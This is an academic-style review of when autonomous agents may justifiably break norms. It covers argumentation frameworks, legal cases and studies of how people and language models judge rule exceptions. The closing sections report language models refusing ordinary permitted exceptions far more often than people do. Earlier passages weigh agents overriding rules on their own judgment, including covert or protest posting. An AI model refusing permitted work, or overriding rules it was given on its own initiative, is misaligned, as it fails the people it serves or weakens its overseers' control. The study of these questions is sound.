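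One precaution is to use a range instead of a single figure, as Boman's decision module does. If the taxi can only estimate that *p* lies between 0.3 and 0.7, a cautious rule compares the lower end with the threshold. Since 0.3 falls short, the taxi obeys the speed limit. This rule will slow the taxi in some real emergencies, so a designer who chooses it must believe that false alarms are common or harmful enough to justify those delays.

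The taxi can also look for better evidence, and the formula shows how much that evidence is worth. At p = 0.5 and with a fine of 4, speeding at once is worth 10 − 4 − 3 = 3. If a doctor on the radio could tell the taxi for certain whether the emergency was real, it would speed only in the real cases, and its expected gain would be 0.5 × 17 = 8.5. The answer is therefore worth 5.5, and the taxi should call first if the delay would reduce its expected gain by less than that. So even when the threshold favours deviating over complying, the agent may do better to gather evidence first.

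Designers can check the taxi's probability estimates against what happened. Of the trips to which it assigned a probability of 0.6, about 60 in 100 should turn out to be real emergencies. Designers also need outcomes from the trips on which the taxi kept to the speed limit, because records of only the trips on which it sped would reveal its false alarms but not how many emergencies it missed.

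## Which reasons justify a deviation

A designer who uses a threshold for deviating has to put a number on what the deviation would achieve. The taxi might speed to save its passenger's life, to get her to a meeting on time, or to show that its owner can afford the fine. The formula works with a number for any of these, so the designer needs another way to decide which of them should count as reasons to deviate.

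### The values a norm serves

A value that normally supports keeping a norm can sometimes support breaking it. Suppose a city bans vehicles from a park to protect the people in it, and enforces the ban with bollards. If someone in the park has a heart attack, the bollards keep the ambulance out and the patient dies. Bench-Capon and Modgil use this case in *When and How to Violate Norms*, adapting a famous example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, to argue that agents should be able to reason about the values behind a norm. These values are things like safety, progress, pleasure and justice, which an action can promote or demote.

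Bench-Capon and Modgil's agent represents its situation as a set of states. The agents' joint action determines the next state, and each transition is labelled with the values it promotes or demotes. A transition that promotes a value gives the agent an argument for doing its part in that transition, and one that demotes a value gives it an argument against. Arguments can attack each other. An attack fails if the value behind the attacked argument ranks above the value behind the attacking one, according to an ordering of values called an audience. The agent may act on the arguments that survive.

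They apply this to the British rule that drivers keep to the left, which prevents collisions and so promotes safety and progress. A car comes up to a stationary obstacle in its lane while another vehicle approaches in the opposite lane. Both could stop safely. Each can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, which gives 25 combinations:

| The car | The oncoming vehicle | Result |
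|---|---|---|
| Continues or slows down | Does anything | The car hits the obstacle and loses both safety and progress |
| Stops | Does anything | The car is safe but makes no progress |
| Changes lane | Continues or slows down | Head-on collision; both lose safety and progress |
| Changes lane | Stops | The car gets past; the other vehicle loses progress |
| Changes lane | Changes lane | The other vehicle loses safety and progress |
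| Changes lane | Mounts the pavement | Pedestrians may be hurt |
| Mounts the pavement | Does anything | Pedestrians may be hurt |

The car loses progress in every case where it obeys the rule, and in most of them it loses safety too. Since obeying defeats at least one of the values that the rule serves, the agent should consider breaking it. One argument for changing lane is that the car would get past the obstacle. Another argument attacks this one because the oncoming vehicle might not stop. The attack succeeds and the car waits if the audience ranks safety above progress, but if the ranking is reversed, the attack fails and the car pulls out. The agent could also dispute the attack's premise, for instance by arguing that the other driver is bound to stop. Bench-Capon and Modgil expect that most people would obey the rule here.

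If there is no oncoming vehicle, the argument from safety fails, so the car may pull out whether its audience ranks safety or progress higher. The method also identifies the best way to break the rule, which here is to change lane, since that endangers nobody on an empty road and mounting the pavement might.

The difference between these two situations resembles a distinction that Slavkovik and colleagues adopt from the moral philosopher Bernard Gert. A violation is strongly justifiable if all impartial agents would publicly allow it, weakly justifiable if only some would, and unjustifiable if none would. Passing an obstacle on an empty road is strongly justifiable if impartial agents disagree only about how to rank safety and progress. Slavkovik and colleagues put the taxi with the sick passenger in the same class, which seems generous. Speeding through a city puts pedestrians at some risk,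 so an impartial person who ranked pedestrians' safety first could object to it.

The road example is also easier than it looks, because traffic law usually lets drivers cross the centre line to pass an obstruction. When such an exception applies, the driver is not deviating from the norm. Bench-Capon and Modgil deliberately set aside whether one applies in a given case. An agent would need the same reasoning in cases that no exception covers, but there it could not check its answer against an exception written by lawmakers.

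The ambulance is a harder case for this method, although most people would find it simple. The arguments for keeping it out and for letting it in are both based on the safety of people in the park. An ordering ranks different values, so it doesn't settle which of these arguments should win. Bench-Capon and Modgil guarantee a single non-empty set of acceptable arguments only if no arguments with the same value attack each other in a circle, and these two do.

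The agent therefore has to consider how far each action promotes safety. An ambulance moving at walking pace with its siren on endangers hardly anyone, while the patient will probably die without it. The agent could use this to attack the premise that the ambulance is dangerous. Alternatively, in *Representing Norms with Extended Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon and Modgil (2019) let an argument attack either another argument or an attack, which they consider a natural way to represent exceptions. The difference in danger could then cancel the attack on letting the ambulance in. With either method, the agent has to estimate degrees of safety. The same applies whenever compliance defeats the norm's only purpose, and deviation seems easiest to defend in those cases.

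### Choosing the labels and the ordering

The result also depends on which values the designer attaches to each action. In Aesop's fable, the grasshopper sings all summer while the ant stores food. In winter she asks the ant for help, he refuses, and she starves. Bench-Capon and Modgil hold that nobody may rank their own lesser values above more important values of others. By that principle, the ant ought to give her food if refusing promotes only his own pleasure and giving saves her life.

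But one could also label the refusal as promoting justice. The grasshopper knew that winter was coming, and a society that feeds everyone who skips the summer's work may not last. If the ant enjoyed her singing, however, he owes her something for it, and justice supports feeding her. These descriptions lead to opposite conclusions about whether he should feed her. An agent that can choose its own labels could justify almost anything, so the labels need as much scrutiny as the ordering.

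Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest deriving the ordering from court decisions and from stories with a moral. They do not propose data mining, because it finds rules that many cases support, while an important exception may rest on a single case. They acknowledge that this may leave several acceptable orderings, and think some diversity among agents could be useful.

Even a complete ordering of individual values may not settle what an agent should do, because most actions affect several values. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) gives the example of a smart home whose sensors detect a teenager smoking marijuana. A legal norm requires the house to alert the police, but norms from the family and the manufacturer support telling only the parents. The assumed ordering ranks legality highest and health lowest. Calling the police promotes legality and health, while telling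 only the parents promotes health, responsibility, autonomy, privacy and good service to the customer.

Liao and colleagues consider two rules for comparing sets of values. Under the first, a set is at least as good as another if, for every value in the other set, it contains a value at least as important. Calling the police is then the better option, because no value is more important than legality. Under the second, a set is at least as good as another if each of its values is at least as important as *some* value in the other. The two options then tie, because both sets contain health, the least important value. Whether the house may break the reporting norm therefore depends on the choice of comparison rule, which the family would probably never hear about.

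### Five reasons and three tests

Singh and Singh also turn to the courts, but for evidence of which reasons people accept for breaking a norm. They prefer rulings to surveys because the parties to a lawsuit have a real stake in it and may contest it for weeks. They hold that the legitimacy of a deviation should determine the sanction, whereas an agent that plans around fines decides whether to deviate based on the sanction.

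They distinguish five reasons, which they mostly illustrate with driverless cars:

- Personal interest. For a machine, this could mean the interest of its maker or operator.
- Client interest. A car crosses a solid line to avoid an accident that might injure its passenger.
- Personal values. A car drives at night with its headlights off, so that prying neighbours can't tell when its passenger comes and goes.
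- Public interest. A car blocks another from merging, so that it won't get in the way of an ambulance.
- Protest. A car blocks a foreign dignitary's route because of human rights violations in his country.

Interests are the easiest of these reasons to build into an agent, because a utility function can represent them. Singh and Singh consider protest beyond current multiagent systems, since the agent would need to analyse a society's past and future.

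A reason from this list is not enough to justify a deviation, as the example of the car without headlights shows. Singh and Singh therefore add three tests, and in principle a defensible act must pass all of them. The tests are based on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory of communicative action, which holds that a person who says something in public implicitly makes three claims to validity. Singh and Singh extend this to any behaviour that norms govern. Suppose a car swerves into the oncoming lane and gives the danger of a crash as its reason. The reason is objectively valid if the evidence shows that the car was about to hit something. It is subjectively valid if the car believed this, even if the belief was false. It is practically valid if the act was justified in its context. The swerve would fail this last test if the car risked several head-on collisions to avoid a minor one.

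The subjective test can rule a deviation unjustified even when it turns out well. Suppose the taxi speeds to get to its next customer sooner, and its current passenger happens to be having a heart attack. Speeding may have been the right response to the emergency, but the taxi did not speed for that reason and would have sped anyway.

The practical test is the least definite of the three. Singh and Singh cite Tesla's announcement of an "assertive" driving mode, in which a car may roll through a stop although traffic laws generally require it to stop completely. Rolling through saves the passenger a few seconds, and we can suppose that the car does it for that purpose. Whether this is justified then depends only on the practical test, which requires the act to be justified in its social context but includes no method for weighing a few seconds against a small risk to pedestrians.

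### The argument scheme and the mortgage

Singh and Singh turn each of the five reasons into an argument scheme, which is a pattern of reasoning that supports a conclusion without guaranteeing it. For client interest, the pattern is:

1. X ought to protect its client's interest.
2. One way for X to do so is to deviate from norm N.
3. So X should deviate from N.

The scheme has three critical questions, one for each test, and an unsatisfactory answer to any of them can defeat the conclusion. Agents can therefore use the scheme to argue about a deviation as well as to decide on one. If the taxi argues that it sped for the sake of its passenger, the city can reply that she was not ill, that the taxi had another motive, or that the street was too crowded.

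The second premise requires only that deviation be *one* way to protect the client. Read literally, the scheme supports speeding even when the taxi could meet an ambulance around the corner. The practical test could cover whether a lawful alternative is available, but a separate critical question would be safer. Singh and Singh expect the critical questions to vary between domains, so the scheme allows this addition.

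Their main example is a banker who decides on mortgage applications. The norms concern the size of the loan relative to the value of the property, the monthly payment relative to the borrower's income, and uniform treatment of borrowers. The banker can deviate by granting a loan that the norms rule out or by refusing one that they support. Deviating to earn a year-end bonus is not practically valid. Relaxing or tightening the thresholds to increase the profit or reduce the risk of the client, presumably the bank, could pass all three tests. A borrower who resists eviction might be protesting against predatory lending while accepting the general norm that people must leave property they do not own.

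Singh and Singh also imagine a volunteer who helps poor borrowers with low literacy fill in their applications. The volunteer has to report each client's income truthfully but overstates it. If the volunteer does this to help the client buy an expensive house, the deviation may be subjectively valid but fail the objective test, because large repayments may not be in the client's interest. If the volunteer does it to compensate for the bank's bias against minorities, Singh and Singh hold that the deviation may pass all three tests.

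This example shows why motives matter, but the outcome for the client also depends on whether she can repay the loan. If she earns too little, she may lose the house whether the volunteer lied out of kindness or to correct an injustice. The overstatement serves her interest only if she could afford the loan on her true income and the bank would have turned her down anyway. The volunteer also acts in secret, whereas Singh and Singh's own standard for protest, which they take from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, requires activists to explain publicly why they are breaking the law, to aim at changing it and to remain peaceful. The bank can't learn about its bias from a false figure on a form, and if it discovers that the figure is false, it may start to distrust every application from that group.

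The five reasons can also conflict. In another variation, the banker follows personal values and relaxes the thresholds for members of the banker's own ethnic group. Singh and Singh suppose that this is a valid exercise of those values but point out that it harms the public interest by treating borrowers of different ethnicities unequally. They call for further critical questions about trade-offs between reasons to resolve the conflict, but do not supply them. It is not clear, though, that the banker's conduct was valid. If practical validity covers the whole social context, then the unequal treatment already counts against the conduct, and the dilemma arises only if the agent makes the mistake of testing each reason in isolation.

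### What the court rulings show

Singh and Singh assign legal examples to each combination of reason and test:

| Reason | Objective | Subjective | Practical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal interest | *Ploof* (a boat in a storm) | No case found | *Re A* (conjoined twins) |
| Client interest | *Jaffee* (a therapist's notes) | No case found | *Tarasoff* (a patient's threat) |
| Personal values | Not possible | *Masterpiece Cakeshop* (a wedding cake) | Conscientious objectors |
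| Public interest | Smoking bans on aircraft | French dress codes | *Andrews* (a citizenship rule) |
| Protest | Known only afterwards | Known afterwards or from statements at the time | *Clay* (Muhammad Ali's draft refusal) |

*Ploof v. Putnam* fits best. Ploof was on Lake Champlain with his family in November 1904 when a storm began. He tied his boat to Putnam's dock without permission, and Putnam's servant untied it. The storm wrecked the boat and injured the family. According to Singh and Singh, the Supreme Court of Vermont held that necessity justified his use of the dock, so it was not trespass.

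Singh and Singh count the case under objective validity because courts had established the facts of the storm. But the ruling on necessity came before any trial. In *Sylvester A. Ploof v. Henry W. Putnam*, Munson (1908) was deciding an appeal on a demurrer, a plea that the plaintiff would have no case even if everything he alleged were true. A jury found for Ploof in 1909, and the Supreme Court of Vermont affirmed its verdict in *Sylvester A. Ploof v. Henry Putnam* (1910). Singh and Singh cite the 1910 date, but that opinion addresses a different question, whether a master is liable for a servant's wilful act. The 1908 ruling is about practical validity, because it settles whether a sailor may use someone else's dock in such a storm and leaves a jury to determine whether there was one.

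The court held that there was no trespass, so one could say that Ploof came under an exception and did not deviate. He still had to judge for himself whether the storm was dangerous enough. The case shows that a reason can be sufficient when lives are at stake, as his family's were, and the other party stands to lose little, as Putnam did from having a boat at his dock. Bench-Capon and Modgil quote a similar principle from Thomas Aquinas, who held that taking another's property in manifest and urgent need is not theft. They add that the law has often rejected this defence. Victorian England, for example, transported people for stealing food.

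The US Supreme Court's ruling in *Masterpiece Cakeshop* doesn't settle whether personal values can justify refusing to provide a cake for a same-sex wedding, as Jack Phillips, a baker in Colorado, did on religious grounds. Singh and Singh use the case to show that a business owner's autonomy does not extend to discrimination, but they leave out that Phillips won. As the National Constitution Center explains, the court ruled for him by seven votes to two because the state's civil rights commission had appeared hostile to his religion. It declined to decide the wider conflict between the First Amendment and civil rights protections.

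In *Masterpiece Cakeshop v. Colorado Civil Rights Commission* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court also found "some force" in Phillips's argument that he was not unreasonable in thinking his refusal lawful. Colorado did not yet recognise same-sex marriage in 2012, and state law gave shopkeepers some latitude to refuse messages they found offensive. If Phillips thought he was acting lawfully, he was not deviating in the sense used here, because he did not knowingly break a norm.

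Singh and Singh's reason for rejecting Phillips's conduct is also problematic. They write that the conduct lacked practical validity because discrimination based on sexual orientation is illegal. If illegality were enough to make an act practically invalid, nobody could ever justify breaking a law. Their better argument draws on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that people ought to uphold their own community's norms under certain conditions, such as that the norms express concern for its members. But he also considered discrimination unjust if it has grave consequences for people outside the group. On this argument, the harm to the couple's dignity counts against Phillips, and one can assess that harm without first asking whether his refusal was legal.

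*Andrews* concerned a resident of Canada who met every requirement for admission to the bar of British Columbia except citizenship. As Singh and Singh summarise it, the Supreme Court of Canada held that the citizenship requirement violated the country's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The court therefore struck down a law rather than excusing someone who had broken one. The other examples for public interest, a smoking ban and a dress code, also fail to show a justified deviation, because they are norms that restrict people. Singh and Singh mention the American civil rights movement as an overlap between public interest and protest, but nothing in the table resembles the car that blocks traffic for an ambulance.

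As Singh and Singh describe them, the other cases are not all clear examples of deviation. In *Re A*, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales held that surgeons could lawfully separate conjoined twins against their parents' wishes, because both children would die without the operation. This is closer to asking an authority for permission than to deviating. In *Jaffee*, a therapist kept the notes of a police officer's sessions from a court for the officer's sake, defying what looked like a legal requirement. The US Supreme Court later recognised the privilege to do so.

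In *Tarasoff*, a patient told his psychiatrist that he intended to kill a classmate, and two months later he did. The psychiatrist had warned some campus police officers but not the victim or her parents. The Supreme Court of California held that the parents could state a claim against the psychiatrist. Singh and Singh treat the case as a limit on a psychiatrist's freedom to protect a client. It also supports their view that there can be a duty to deviate, because the psychiatrist may have been at fault for following the norm of confidentiality too closely.

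The US Supreme Court overturned Muhammad Ali's conviction for refusing the draft in *Clay* because the draft board had given no reason for denying him an exemption. The court did not have to approve of his protest. Singh and Singh also suggest that a protest proves objectively valid if the norm later changes. But success is poor evidence that a protest was justified, since a campaign for a bad cause can succeed and powerful opponents can defeat a good one.

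The table cell that matters most for the taxi is empty, because Singh and Singh found no case law on speeding to hospital, their common example of a deviation based on a belief about one's own interests. They think this is because police officers and other officials waive such violations, at least when nobody else comes to harm. Court rulings are therefore a biased sample of deviations, since those that everybody accepts seldom reach a judge. Singh and Singh value litigation because it concentrates on borderline cases, but an agent that learned only from these would learn little about ordinary ones. They also acknowledge that their theories and cases reflect a Western democratic perspective, and that personal interest might be a weaker reason in collectivist cultures.

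The five reasons and three tests are still useful questions to ask about a deviation, since they do not depend on the rulings. The rulings support narrower conclusions. Danger to life can outweigh a property right, and a professional's duty to a client can justify withholding information until someone else is in danger. *Masterpiece Cakeshop* and *Clay* were both decided on how officials had handled a person's reasons, so they add a duty for those who review deviations to handle such reasons properly. But the rulings provide almost no support for letting a machine break norms to promote its owner's values or its own idea of the public interest.

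### Reasons that permit and reasons that require

Even if everyone agrees on which reasons count, an agent still has to combine them. Slavkovik and colleagues adapt a model by the philosopher Chris Tucker that separately scores the different roles a reason can play. For options *a* and *b*, the justifying weight JW(a‖b) measures how strongly the agent's reasons support choosing *a* rather than *b*. The requiring weight RW(a‖b) measures how strongly they count against choosing *b* rather than *a*. The agent uses the commending weight CW(a) to rank the options that remain acceptable after these comparisons.

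A reason can justify an act without requiring it. Suppose a taxi could make room for a delivery van by mounting the kerb, which the traffic code allows in such cases, but doing so might damage a wheel. The risk of damage justifies staying on the road but does not require it, since the taxi's owner may be willing to take the risk. Staying and moving could then both be acceptable.

Option *a* is acceptable against *b* if

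JW(a‖b) ≥ RW(b‖a)

and it is required against *b* if

RW(a‖b) > JW(b‖a)

If *a* is required against *b*, then *b* is not acceptable against *a*. With more than two options, the agent compares every pair, and an option wins if it is acceptable against all the others.

The worked example is the agent deciding whether to post images that a social media platform bans, here ones that show breastfeeding or how to check for breast cancer. It can obey the ban, post the images covertly, or post them openly in protest and accept the penalty. Compared with obeying, protest has three reasons in its favour:

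| Reason | Option it supports | Justifying weight | Requiring weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | Protest | 3 | 2 |
| Pressure for reform | Protest | 3 | 2 |
| Taking an open, intelligible stance | Protest | 2 | 1 |
| **Total for protest** | | **8** | **5** |
| Avoiding a ban | Obey | 2 | 2 |
| Preserving general compliance | Obey | 2 | 1 |
| **Total for obeying** | | **4** | **3** |

Protest is acceptable compared with obeying because its justifying weight of 8 is at least as great as the requiring weight of 3 for obeying. It is also required, because its requiring weight of 5 exceeds the justifying weight of 4 for obeying. Compared with covert posting, protest is acceptable because its justifying weight of 6 is at least as great as the requiring weight of 4 for covert posting, and required because its requiring weight of 4 exceeds the justifying weight of 3 for covert posting.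 Protest is required in both comparisons, so the agent protests.

Suppose that avoiding a ban has a justifying weight of 3 instead of 2, perhaps because the agent's account took years to build. The total for obeying rises to 5. The total for protest, also 5, no longer exceeds it, so protest is not required and obeying becomes acceptable. The choice between them then depends on the commending weights, but Slavkovik and colleagues assign none in the example. One extra point for covert posting would have the same effect in the other comparison. They chose the weights themselves and comment briefly on each reason, but they give no method for measuring its strength.

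However, the conclusion that the agent *may* protest is much more robust. The requiring weight for obeying would have to rise from 3 to 9 before protest became unacceptable. A single score would hide this difference. If the agent compared only the justifying weights, protest would win 8 to 4 at first and 8 to 5 after the change, and the comparison would not show that the agent had gained permission to obey. Designers who can't measure reasons precisely should therefore rely more on the model's permissions than on its requirements, at least with weights like these.

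If the requiring weight for obeying rose to 9 and the other weights kept their original values, neither option would be acceptable against the other. That may accurately describe a moral dilemma, but the agent would still have to act, and the model has no rule for choosing when no option is acceptable.

The model also lets an agent count any consideration as a reason. If the car whose owner likes to flaunt his wealth gives flaunting a justifying weight of 10, it may find speeding acceptable on every trip. The model therefore needs a rule that limits which considerations count as reasons before the agent weighs them. Singh and Singh's practical test could provide this rule, as could a norm that excludes certain reasons in Raz's sense.

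### Sincere but mistaken

Suppose the passenger clutches her chest, and the taxi concludes that she is having a heart attack. It speeds to the hospital without harming anyone, and doctors find that she was having a panic attack. The taxi acted on what it believed, and a real heart attack would have been a good reason to speed.

For Bench-Capon and Modgil, the argument for speeding rests on an assumption about the current state, which other arguments can attack. During the drive, the taxi may have had no argument against this assumption, so speeding was acceptable to an audience that ranks the passenger's life first. The doctors' finding later defeats the assumption, and therefore the argument for speeding. Because the method evaluates whichever arguments are available at the time, the same decision can be acceptable during the drive and unacceptable an hour later. The method has no separate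 category for an agent that reasoned well from a false belief.

The taxi passes Singh and Singh's subjective test but fails their objective test, and it is unclear whether its deviation was justified. If an act has to pass all three tests, it was not. Yet in discussing legal practice, they allow that a mere belief can sometimes be enough, as in their example of speeding to hospital. They add that people are unlikely to accept the violation if it harms someone else. That makes the verdict depend partly on luck, because two taxis could have the same evidence and take the same risk, and only the one that harmed a cyclist would have acted wrongly.

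In the model of Slavkovik and colleagues, the taxi weighs its reasons as they appear to it, so an honest mistake doesn't make its choice irrational. The institution then checks the taxi's justification, which must be relevant, consistent with the taxi's account and not contradicted by reliable evidence. If the justification fails, the institution puts the taxi in the same category as one that sped to save time. The justification would fail if the taxi claimed that the passenger was having a heart attack, because the diagnosis contradicts that, but it could pass if the taxi claimed only that she showed signs of one.

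The taxi might do even better by offering its ignorance as an excuse. Slavkovik and colleagues report classifications in which limited knowledge is an excuse, and their procedure treats a violation with an accepted excuse as unintentional. It would be wrong to call the taxi's violation unintentional, since the taxi knew it was speeding and was mistaken only about the reason for doing so.

None of these accounts directly addresses whether the mistake was reasonable, as the Supreme Court did when it considered Phillips's belief that he was acting lawfully. A taxi that misread ambiguous symptoms differs from one that failed to seek evidence it could easily have obtained. If the taxi had time to consult a doctor by radio and did not, it acted unreasonably even though it was sincere, and it would have acted unreasonably even if the passenger really had been having a heart attack.

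## How people and language models judge exceptions

Courts mostly hear borderline cases, so we learn little from their rulings about the deviations that everyone accepts. Psychologists can study these by describing a situation to people and asking whether it is all right to break the rule. Computer scientists have since put similar questions to language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text. Companies now use these models as agents that must follow written policies, which never cover every case.

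### Jumping the queue

In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied the norm against cutting in line, which nearly everyone knows. They recruited 407 people on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small tasks, and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read about a queue at a deli, a bathroom or an airport security check, and about people who had reasons for skipping it. The study used 25 reasons in all, including a deli customer who had dropped his soup spoon and needed another, someone in the bathroom line who was about to vomit, and a traveller whose flight left in 20 minutes.

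For each reason, participants judged whether skipping the queue was acceptable, yes or no. They also rated how much better or worse off it would leave the person cutting in, various people in the line, and the line as a whole, and said how things would turn out if everyone in that situation cut in.

People disagreed about each reason, and the share who said yes varied by degrees from one reason to the next. If they had been applying a simple rule, nearly all of them would have given the same answer about each reason. Awad and colleagues also considered a rule based on what the queue is for, under which people may skip it unless they want the main service. A customer could then skip the queue to ask for a spoon but not to order a sandwich. The answers did not fit this rule either. In an extended version with 403 participants, reported in *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues,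 2022), 88 per cent would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar order first, even though food is a deli's main service. Only 5 per cent would let a traveller whose flight left in three hours go to the front.

The rating about everyone doing the same had the strongest correlation with the verdict. Expected harm to the people in line also predicted the verdict, but the benefit to the person cutting in did not, which is surprising given how many people made way for the diabetic. One possible explanation is that the question about everyone already captures urgency. Few customers need sugar at once, so letting all of them go first would hardly slow the line, whereas letting everyone who wanted a sandwich go first would eliminate it. Similarly, a city could tolerate speeding by every taxi with a dying passenger, but speeding by every late taxi would make the limit largely ineffective.

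These are correlations, and the verdicts may have influenced the ratings. Someone who has already decided that a queue-jumper is in the wrong may rate the consequences as worse. Half the participants gave their verdicts before the ratings and half after, and Awad and colleagues found no effect of order on the verdicts for any of the 25 reasons. Asking people to consider the consequences first therefore did not change their verdicts, but this does not establish that they had already based those verdicts on the consequences.

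### A preference model of the verdicts

To build such judgements into a machine, Awad and colleagues extend the conditional preference network, or CP-net. A CP-net stores statements such as "if the meal is meat, red wine is better than white, other things being equal". It has no place for facts about the situation that nobody chooses, or for estimates of consequences. Their SEP-net adds both, which gives it three sets of variables:

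- Scenario variables (S) describe the situation. For the taxi, these could be the type of road and the reason for hurrying.
- Evaluation variables (E) are estimates, such as the risk to pedestrians or the harm if every taxi in this situation sped. A function assigns each one a value.
- Preference variables (P) are the choices, here whether to speed or keep to the limit. A table ranks the options for each combination of the variables they depend on.

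Scenario variables don't depend on any other variables. Evaluation variables can depend on scenario variables and on each other, and preference variables can depend on variables of all three kinds. The network compares two outcomes only if they have the same scenario and the same values for the evaluation variables. It can therefore rank speeding against obeying the speed limit when a passenger is dying, but it can't rank speeding for a dying passenger against speeding for a late one.

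A preference may depend on the scenario directly or through the estimates. If the taxi's table rules out speeding whenever the road passes a school, the taxi needs no estimates there. Awad and colleagues identify the direct route with fast, rule-based thinking and the route through the estimates with slow deliberation, which people use to work out when to override a rule. In the journal version, *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024) report that an SEP-net predicted participants' judgements better than standard machine-learning methods, including XGBoost and support vector machines. This result is evidence about how people judge one norm, and in the earlier version they state that their work describes what people think is right, not what is right.

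### An early test of language models

Jin and colleagues combined the queue with two other norms in MoralExceptQA, a test for language models with 148 short cases. In 54 of them, a stranger asks a man named Hank to do something to his neighbour's property, and either offers him money or threatens to kill his son if he refuses. Only 3 per cent of participants thought Hank could break all the neighbour's windows for $100, but 87 per cent thought he could paint over a mural by the neighbour's daughter to save his son's life. Levine et al. (2024) explain judgements about breaking rules through a "virtual bargain", an imagined negotiation whose result determines whether breaking the rule is permissible. In the mural case, the neighbour would surely agree to lose the mural to prevent a child's death.

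The third norm was new to everyone. A summer camp bans "cannonballing", or jumping into the pool curled up, either because the splashes ruin children's artwork or because the noise distracts them. The reason given determines which jumps defeat the ban's purpose. When the ban protected the artwork, 32 per cent would allow a jump by a small girl who makes a big splash but little noise. But purpose was not decisive, because when the ban was about noise, 70 per cent would let a child jump in to escape a bee, however loud the jump.

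The models had to predict whether people tended to accept each breach. InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, was right 64 per cent of the time, barely better than the 61 per cent it would have scored by always answering no. In almost 99 per cent of its mistakes, it rejected a breach that people accepted. Jin and colleagues then had it answer questions before giving its verdict, including what the rule was for and who would gain or lose from the breach. This raised its F1 score, a measure that gives less credit for always choosing the more common answer, from 54 to 64. But its accuracy rose only from 64 to 66 per cent, because new mistakes from being too lenient offset most of the drop in mistakes from being too strict.

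It also did not help the model predict how divided people were. The average gap between its probabilities and the share of people who said yes stayed at 0.38, compared with 0.26 for always answering no. The hardest preliminary question was whether an action fitted the rule's purpose, and InstructGPT's F1 score on it was lower than that of random guessing. In 79 per cent of its explanations, the model quoted the rule without mentioning what was special about the case. It would forbid cannonballing to protect an art class even on a day with no art class.

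InstructGPT is now obsolete, and later studies with other scenarios had mixed results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Takemoto in which larger models matched people's overall preferences about moral dilemmas, but expressed them with near certainty where people were divided. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) finds that 19 of 22 models favoured keeping the rule in basic scenarios, and that most developers' newer models did so more strongly than their older ones. Adding details about consequences, emotions or relationships moved most models towards breaking the rule. This shift could be sensible, since such details can be good reasons, but it could also make an agent easy to manipulate. For example, a passenger who is not ill might get the taxi to speed by pleading.

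### Policies that people would bend

DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, asked 303 Americans and 13 language models what they would do themselves in ten situations governed by a policy, because predicting other people's verdicts differs from making the decision. Each situation had six versions, and each person saw one randomly chosen version of each situation. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the most recent was from 2025.

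In one situation, a friend who is baking a birthday cake has asked you to buy flour but not to pay more than $10, and the cheapest flour costs $10.01. Of the people who saw this version, 92 per cent would buy the flour. When a family's income is one dollar above the limit for immediate food stamps, 79 per cent would provide them anyway. In the situation closest to the taxi's, a driver waiting at a red light with no other cars around sees someone faint on the pavement ahead, and 83 per cent would drive through the light to help.

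The models refused almost every time in most situations. DiSorbo and colleagues found that OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people on all 60 versions, Anthropic's on 58, Meta's on 55 and Google's on 48. People became more lenient as the case for an exception got stronger. For a pizza chain that delivers only within 10 miles, 91 per cent of people refused an order from 15 miles beyond that limit, but 60 per cent accepted one from 0.01 miles beyond it. The models mostly refused regardless of the distance.

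The ten situations mix two questions that an agent should keep separate: how far it would depart from the policy, and how strong its reason is. The flour and pizza versions differ in the size of the departure. In the red-light versions, the violation is always the same and only the reason changes, from someone shivering to someone fainting. A taxi can have a trivial reason for driving at 51 or a strong one for driving at 70. A model that learned to overlook small excesses might not recognise an emergency.

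Some of the cases may not involve deviation. In one case, a shirt company accepts returns only of shirts in their original condition, and a customer received a shirt that was already torn. Seventy-three per cent of participants would accept the return, and the shirt was arguably still in its original condition because it arrived torn. If so, the participants may have interpreted the policy sensibly and the models may have misread it.

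The yes-or-no format also excludes asking whoever set the policy. OpenAI's GPT-4o would not buy the flour at $10.01 but proposed to tell the friend about the price. That would be reasonable if the flour were $5 over the limit, but for one cent the call is more trouble than the extra cent is worth, and the friend may end up without flour. DiSorbo and colleagues accept that strictness can be better where exceptions have serious legal consequences or affect many people. They also suggest that professionals might follow policies more closely than their lay participants did. For example, a welfare officer who makes an exception for one family above the limit has to treat the next such family the same way.

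### Prompts, labels and explanations

DiSorbo and colleagues first tried to make the models more flexible by telling them to reason from outcomes (consequentialism), duties (deontology) or character (virtue ethics). The models still refused, but gave reasons that fit the assigned framework. As a consequentialist, GPT-4o declined to buy the flour because overspending by a cent might upset the friend, and as a virtue ethicist it declined because honouring the request showed integrity.

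Having a model reason step by step before answering helped slightly. For GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, the average gap between its refusal rate and people's fell from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points. The number of versions with a significant difference also fell, from 60 to 51, but that comparison is less reliable because DiSorbo and colleagues collected only 10 answers per version with this method, against 1,000 without it, and differences are harder to detect in small samples.

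Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples, worked much better. Some models learned from people's yes-or-no answers alone, and others from the answers together with the reasons people gave, which averaged about 18 words in total. The table gives the average gap from people's refusal rates in percentage points:

| Model | No further training | Trained on answers | Trained on explained answers | Trained on explained answers, tested on other situations |
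|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.6 | 29.3 | 15.9 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4 | 16.2 | 21.9 | 15.8 |

DiSorbo and colleagues conclude that explanations were critical. Their results support this for GPT-4o, which did better with 50 explained answers per situation than with 303 unexplained ones. But the researchers could train it on only four or five of the ten situations, because OpenAI's platform rejected the other training data. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was trained on all ten, with 303 examples of either kind, and matched people's judgments slightly better without explanations. The advantage of explanations may therefore depend on the model or the amount of data.

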